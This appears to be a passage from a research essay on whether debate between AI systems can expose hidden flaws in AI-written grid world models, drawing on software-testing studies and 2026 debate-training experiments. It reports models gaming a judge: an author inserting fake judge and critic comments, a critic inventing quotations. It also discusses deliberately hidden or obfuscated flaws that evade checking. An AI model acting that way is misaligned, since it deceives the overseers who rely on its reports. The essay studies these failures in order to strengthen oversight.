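Records of software failures suggest that most bugs need very few conditions to trigger them. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data with earlier studies, counting how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a device that failed when two conditions held together, an altitude setting of zero and a flow below 2.2 litres per minute.

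| Software | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | Testing all pairs of settings could detect 97% of flaws; the most complex failure needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug databases | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures; none needed more than six |
| Planning software on a NASA spacecraft | Tests of all pairs of inputs | Found over 80% of two classes of planning bug, but only about half of engine and interface bugs |
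| 15 commercial operating systems | Tests of selected functions | Testing single values triggered more than 80% of the errors detected |

No failure in the NASA data system needed more than six conditions either. Kuhn and colleagues found no clear sign that the bugs that survive until release are the complicated ones. Failures in the released products, the medical devices and commercial operating systems, were if anything easier to trigger than those in software still under development.

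This is good evidence about ordinary software, though it has gaps. The medical study dropped 233 of its 342 recalls because the reports didn't contain enough information to count the conditions, and complicated failures could be overrepresented among the dropped recalls. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that tests of combinations may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. A blackout is usually a sequence of events, and the ten failures in a row from earlier examples would be this kind of case.

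The counts refer to conditions, not components. The device failure above needs two conditions, but the faulty code can be a single line that runs only when both hold. An accident can also involve several components and need only one condition. Kuhn and colleagues put the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in this group, because it required only a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor, Ariane 4, had reached. The relay flaw also needs only one condition, a cold enough night. Testers can easily trigger such failures once they think to include the right value.

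The bugs in these studies were accidents, so deliberate flaws don't have to follow the same pattern. Programmers seldom write code that depends on many conditions at once, but a dishonest author could write a line that runs only when twenty conditions hold. If each condition independently had an even chance of holding in a test, about one test in a million would reach that line.

### The cost of searching combinations

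Some errors in the grid model may appear only when a critic changes several modules together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The table assumes that each run of the verifier takes one minute and that the critic has 1,000 computers.

| Modules changed together | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | About 1 minute |
| 2 | 523,776 | About 9 hours |
| 3 | About 178 million | About 4 months |
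| 6 | About 1.6 quadrillion | About 3 million years |

Software testers avoid most of this work by testing many combinations at once. They use a covering array, which is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any larger chosen number of settings. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values. There are about 48 million ways to choose four settings and give each a value, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so about 20,000 tests can cover them all.

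A small covering array for the grid is easy to construct. Suppose each module can run under normal or stressed conditions, such as mild or extreme cold, and has its own number from 0 to 1,023, written with ten binary digits. Each digit gets two runs. The first stresses the modules with a 1 in that position and keeps the others normal, and the second reverses the two groups. Any two modules differ in at least one digit, so these 20 runs include each of them stressed while the other is normal. With one more run in which every module is stressed and another in which none is, 22 runs cover all four combinations of conditions for every pair.

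Testing larger combinations takes surprisingly few runs. If the critic picks each module's condition at random in every run, about 2,800 runs have a 99% chance of covering every combination of conditions in every group of six modules. When a run fails, the critic can find which modules the failure depends on by returning modules to normal in blocks. This takes about ten more runs for each module involved, as long as returning a module to normal never causes a new failure.

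So the number of combinations is a much smaller obstacle than the table suggests. It is harder to know whether a run has failed. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, notes that testing normally requires an expected output for each test. For software, the specification can provide this. For a world model, the expected output is what the real grid would do, and no operator can put 512 chosen parts of a grid under stress to find out. Past records contain only the combinations that have occurred. A more detailed simulator could supply the missing answers, but it might share the model's errors.

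Changing modules to their most pessimistic versions doesn't require this knowledge, because the verifier checks whether its bound still holds. But covering arrays work badly for these changes, because a run that makes half the modules pessimistic at once will almost certainly break the bound, whether or not any of them contains an error. The critic can therefore change only a few modules at a time, which brings back much of the work shown in the table.

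Even for software, covering arrays can miss bugs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, covering all combinations of four to six factors revealed every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it adds that this does not guarantee finding all defects.

### Rules that keep errors in one place

The climate evidence suggests a rule that authors must not tune several modules together to match a total. In the relay example, the author would have to set the repair time to the three hours shown in repair records and leave the total outage too low. The shortfall would then remain as evidence of an error somewhere. Following the rule would make the forecast less accurate, at least in familiar conditions, and an operator may object to using a model that is known to be wrong about last year.

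An experiment with neural networks that imitate convection in a climate model gives some idea of this trade-off. O'Loughlin and colleagues report that a network not required to conserve energy and water was the most accurate in a climate like the one it was trained on. In a climate four degrees warmer, two networks trained to conserve them did better. The experiment tested physical laws rather than a ban on joint tuning, but it shows how a change that makes a model more accurate in ordinary conditions can make it less accurate in the unusual conditions that a safety proof mostly concerns.

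Measurements at the boundaries between modules would also have exposed the relay error, because a failure log would have contained forty failures where the module predicted twenty. The halving search needs these measurements too. Power companies already meter many of their lines, but a complete set of measurements would be expensive. O'Loughlin suggests that a shortage of observations was one reason scientists in AMIP couldn't trace more errors.

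Limiting which modules may interact reduces the number of combinations a critic has to consider. On the 32-by-32 map, where modules exchange data only with their neighbours, there are 1,984 connected pairs instead of 523,776, and 5,764 connected groups of three instead of 178 million. But adding one module that affects all the others, such as the weather, adds 1,024 pairs and 523,776 groups of three. Leaving the weather out of the model doesn't avoid this, because the real relays would still get cold at the same time. Limiting interactions therefore helps only where the real grid has few connections.

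Authors would also need to follow Schneider's rule and keep every earlier version of each module working, so that a critic can put an old one back. That takes discipline, since any change to a boundary between modules can break the old versions. Lenhard accepts that programmers could in principle keep large programs clean, but he thinks deadlines and limited budgets usually prevent it. AI systems could make the rewriting much cheaper. They could also reintroduce joint tuning without anyone noticing, because an author rewarded for the whole model's accuracy has a reason to let one module's error compensate for another's.

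## Whether AI authors produce flaws that cannot be located

Suppose that critics find nothing wrong with an AI-written grid model, and a blackout later shows that the model was false. Perhaps nobody looked closely at the faulty module, or a critic looked but wasn't good enough to recognise the error. In either case, the operator could have avoided the problem with more reading or better critics, without changing the rules of debate, the structure of the model or the safety margin. The safety argument was obfuscated only if no feasible search would have found the error.

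The physics debates of 2020 don't show which explanation is usually right, because few people searched for each error. The debaters were also human, whereas AI systems trained to satisfy a judge would write future world models.

### Training AI systems to debate

In 2026, two teams trained language models to debate mathematics problems. In both experiments, the author's answers became more accurate and the critic learned to exploit the judge.

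The larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family as both Alice, who solved a competition-style problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

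Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. She inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob, and by 60% of the way through training almost all her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Rewarding her directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on correct answers.

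Bob also tried to fool the judge. In early runs he wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the word limit might also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. The other team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve. According to Kenton and colleagues, that team's critic learned to win with spurious objections.

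Both experiments measured how often the judge was misled, not whether a flaw could be located. Obfuscation was also unlikely because solutions to competition problems are short enough for a critic to check every line or solve the problem again.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to separating a critic's abilities in two further tests, where they rewarded Bob using the correct answers. In one, he learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately as right or wrong. In the other, he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. Bob could therefore recognise more errors than he could persuade the judge to accept. But he could have classified a solution by working out the answer himself, without knowing which of Alice's lines was wrong. A test of whether he could locate errors would have required him to mark the first false line.

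Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she made unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. After training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. These results are mildly reassuring because Alice's errors were obvious and training made her more honest, but the model was already old by 2026, and a short solution gave her little room to hide anything.

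In one failed attempt, Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solutions in numbered steps of limited length, with no critic. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version without a critic, and then fell quickly. Numbered steps restrict an author much less than modules with testable contracts do, but the result suggests that requiring a tidy format is not enough by itself to keep an author honest.

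### A test of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, so training systems to play it might seem a more direct test. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), presented at an AAAI symposium, describes such an attempt. The prover defended an answer to a reading-comprehension question by splitting the answer into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability of being true. Guan and Hou started with a small language model of about 1 billion parameters in each role. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims against the text.

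Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely relevant to the answer they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou think the cause is structural, because a good strategy can exist in theory even when training cannot find it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about subclaims. If another system can identify which subclaims are false, it can also find the flaw.

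They acknowledge that they did not build a test with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They would first get the players to learn reliably, then test them on deep arguments that contain hidden errors and take much more work to check than to write. Until someone does that, the failure shows only that the protocol can be hard to learn.

### What the debate safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* presents one for an AI research assistant working inside a sealed datacentre. It describes a hypothetical process, M, that would expand every argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge examine every branch. M would take far too much computation to run, and debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with much less. An obfuscated argument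 can make their answers differ, because M would reach the false step and a debate might not.

The safety case therefore assumes a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and requires a mathematical proof that the protocol's answers approximate those of M. It also requires evidence that small errors in the inputs to M wouldn't change its conclusions, but the space for that evidence is blank. It lists whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted" as an open question for experiments.

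The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for the proof. The corrected proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that the protocol protects against obfuscation if its assumptions hold. Experiments are still needed to determine whether trained AI authors obfuscate often enough to justify a protocol that also rejects fragile but honest arguments.

The safety case also requires that a few mistakes can't do great harm, so that further training can correct the system as it works. This is plausible for a research assistant whose datacentre the developers regularly reset. But the grid's regulator might approve a model only once, and a single flaw could cause a blackout before anyone retrained the AI that wrote the model. The regulator would therefore need stronger evidence that such flaws are rare.

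### The 722 manuscripts

AI systems already write long arguments that few people can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Many came with proofs in the proof assistant Lean, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that about half the results had not been fully verified.

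A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct claims, hypotheses and a citation. The sign error could clearly be located, and it spread as a wrong shared premise could spread through a grid model.

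Outside readers' findings are less clear. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that researchers identified errors after the release, but it describes only errors that OpenAI corrected. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it found those errors in an internal audit. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the manuscripts. That figure is a poor guide to how many contain serious errors, because it counts only those in which somebody found one within a day.

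In most of the manuscripts, any undetected error was most likely missed because nobody had looked for it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard examined 30 in his own field and thought seven were relevant. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. The model, by contrast, produced an average result with computing resources equivalent to only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

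Some critics may also have been too weak. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* reports Melissa Lee's account of asking GPT-5.6 Sol to assess one of the prominent results. Its assessment was that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The article mentions no specific error, and a critic could make the same complaint about a correct proof. A colleague of Lee's tried to read another manuscript and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a reviewer. Unclear writing makes errors harder to find, but someone who fills in the missing steps may still find them.

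### Kempe's proof

A long delay in finding an error doesn't show that the search was infeasible. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong.

Kempe had to colour a region whose neighbours already used all four colours. To free one, he swapped two colours throughout a connected chain of regions. In the hardest case he made two such swaps. Either swap is harmless alone, but the first can change the chain the second depends on, and two neighbouring regions can then end up with the same colour. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

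Anyone could check Heawood's map by hand, so earlier readers could have located the error. They had either not looked hard enough or not recognised what they saw. They also had no separate reason to doubt the conclusion, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976. Because the conclusion was true, Kempe's mistake was not a flaw in the sense used here. A critic who knows that the grid model's outage total is wrong has a much stronger reason to keep searching.

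Heawood's approach also suggests how to locate the flaw in a false proof. If someone finds a counterexample to the theorem, a critic can follow the proof for that one case and look for the first statement that isn't true of it. This is much like feeding recorded power flows into half of the grid model. The method fails only if the intermediate statements are too hard to check even for a single case.

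Mathematicians could recognise an obfuscated argument among the 722 manuscripts if they had a counterexample to one of the theorems but no feasible search, even using the counterexample, could find the false step. The news reports from the first days describe no such case. It can't happen with a proof written out in full, because a critic can check every line. But if a proof replaces an enormous calculation with a phrase such as "a routine calculation shows", an error in that calculation could be infeasible to find.

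The manuscripts could become better evidence as people formalise more of them. Each attempt will either produce a proof that Lean accepts or get stuck at a particular step. Researchers will learn more by recording the human and computer time spent before finding each error than by counting the days since publication, since eleven years could include very little serious checking.

### An experiment with a known answer

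A similar test for world models needs a world the researchers fully understand, because nobody can list every error in a model of a real grid. They could build a simulated grid with 1,024 modules and treat it as reality. An AI author would receive the grid's manuals, maintenance records and ten years of ordinary operating data, but not the simulator's code. It would then write a world model with the same module boundaries as the simulator.

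To find the flaws, the researchers would take an author's model that wrongly passes the verifier and replace its modules with the true ones, first one at a time and then in groups, until the verdict changed. For the main test, they would collect 200 models in which a single module causes the wrong verdict.

Each critic would learn that the verdict is wrong but not why. It could read the whole model and compare 50 modules of its choice with the simulated reality. Choosing at random would find the flaw in about ten of the 200 models. A critic that found 100 would clearly have learned something from reading. The researchers would then vary the critic's ability and the computation it may use for reading, while keeping the limit of 50 comparisons:

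| Why the error went unfound | What the researchers would see |
|---|---|
| Nobody looked | An ordinary critic finds it, using no more computation than the author did |
| The critic was weak | An ordinary critic misses it, but a more capable or better-trained one finds it with the same computation |
| The search was infeasible | Better critics with far more computation still do no better than chance |

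If every available critic failed to find a flaw, that wouldn't prove the search is infeasible, since a later critic might succeed. The researchers could therefore plant some flaws themselves. Ordinary ones, such as treating relay failures as independent, would show whether the critics are competent. Others could be made very hard to find, such as two modules that conflict only on an input that nobody can find without factoring a 617-digit number. If critics found the ordinary planted flaws but did as badly on the author's own errors as on the hard ones, obfuscation would be the best explanation.

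The researchers could also repeat the experiment with models of 64, 256 and 1,024 modules, letting the critics make as many comparisons as they need. If the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of modules, the critics are searching blindly. If it grows by only one or two each time the model doubles in size, they can tell which half contains the flaw.

The researchers should also offer the author a reward for finding the flaw in its own work, and let it use all its working notes. If it finds the flaw easily, the flaw was not obfuscated, though the author may have hidden it deliberately. They should separately count the cases where a critic names the right module but the judge doesn't believe the critic. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest there could be many of these.

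To learn whether training causes obfuscation, researchers could compare AI authors rewarded for accurate forecasts with AI authors rewarded when critics find nothing. If they examined 300 flawed models from the second group and found no flaw that appeared infeasible to locate, they could be 95% confident that such flaws occur in no more than about 1% of that group's flawed models. The result might not hold for a more capable author, or for a real grid that doesn't divide so neatly into modules.
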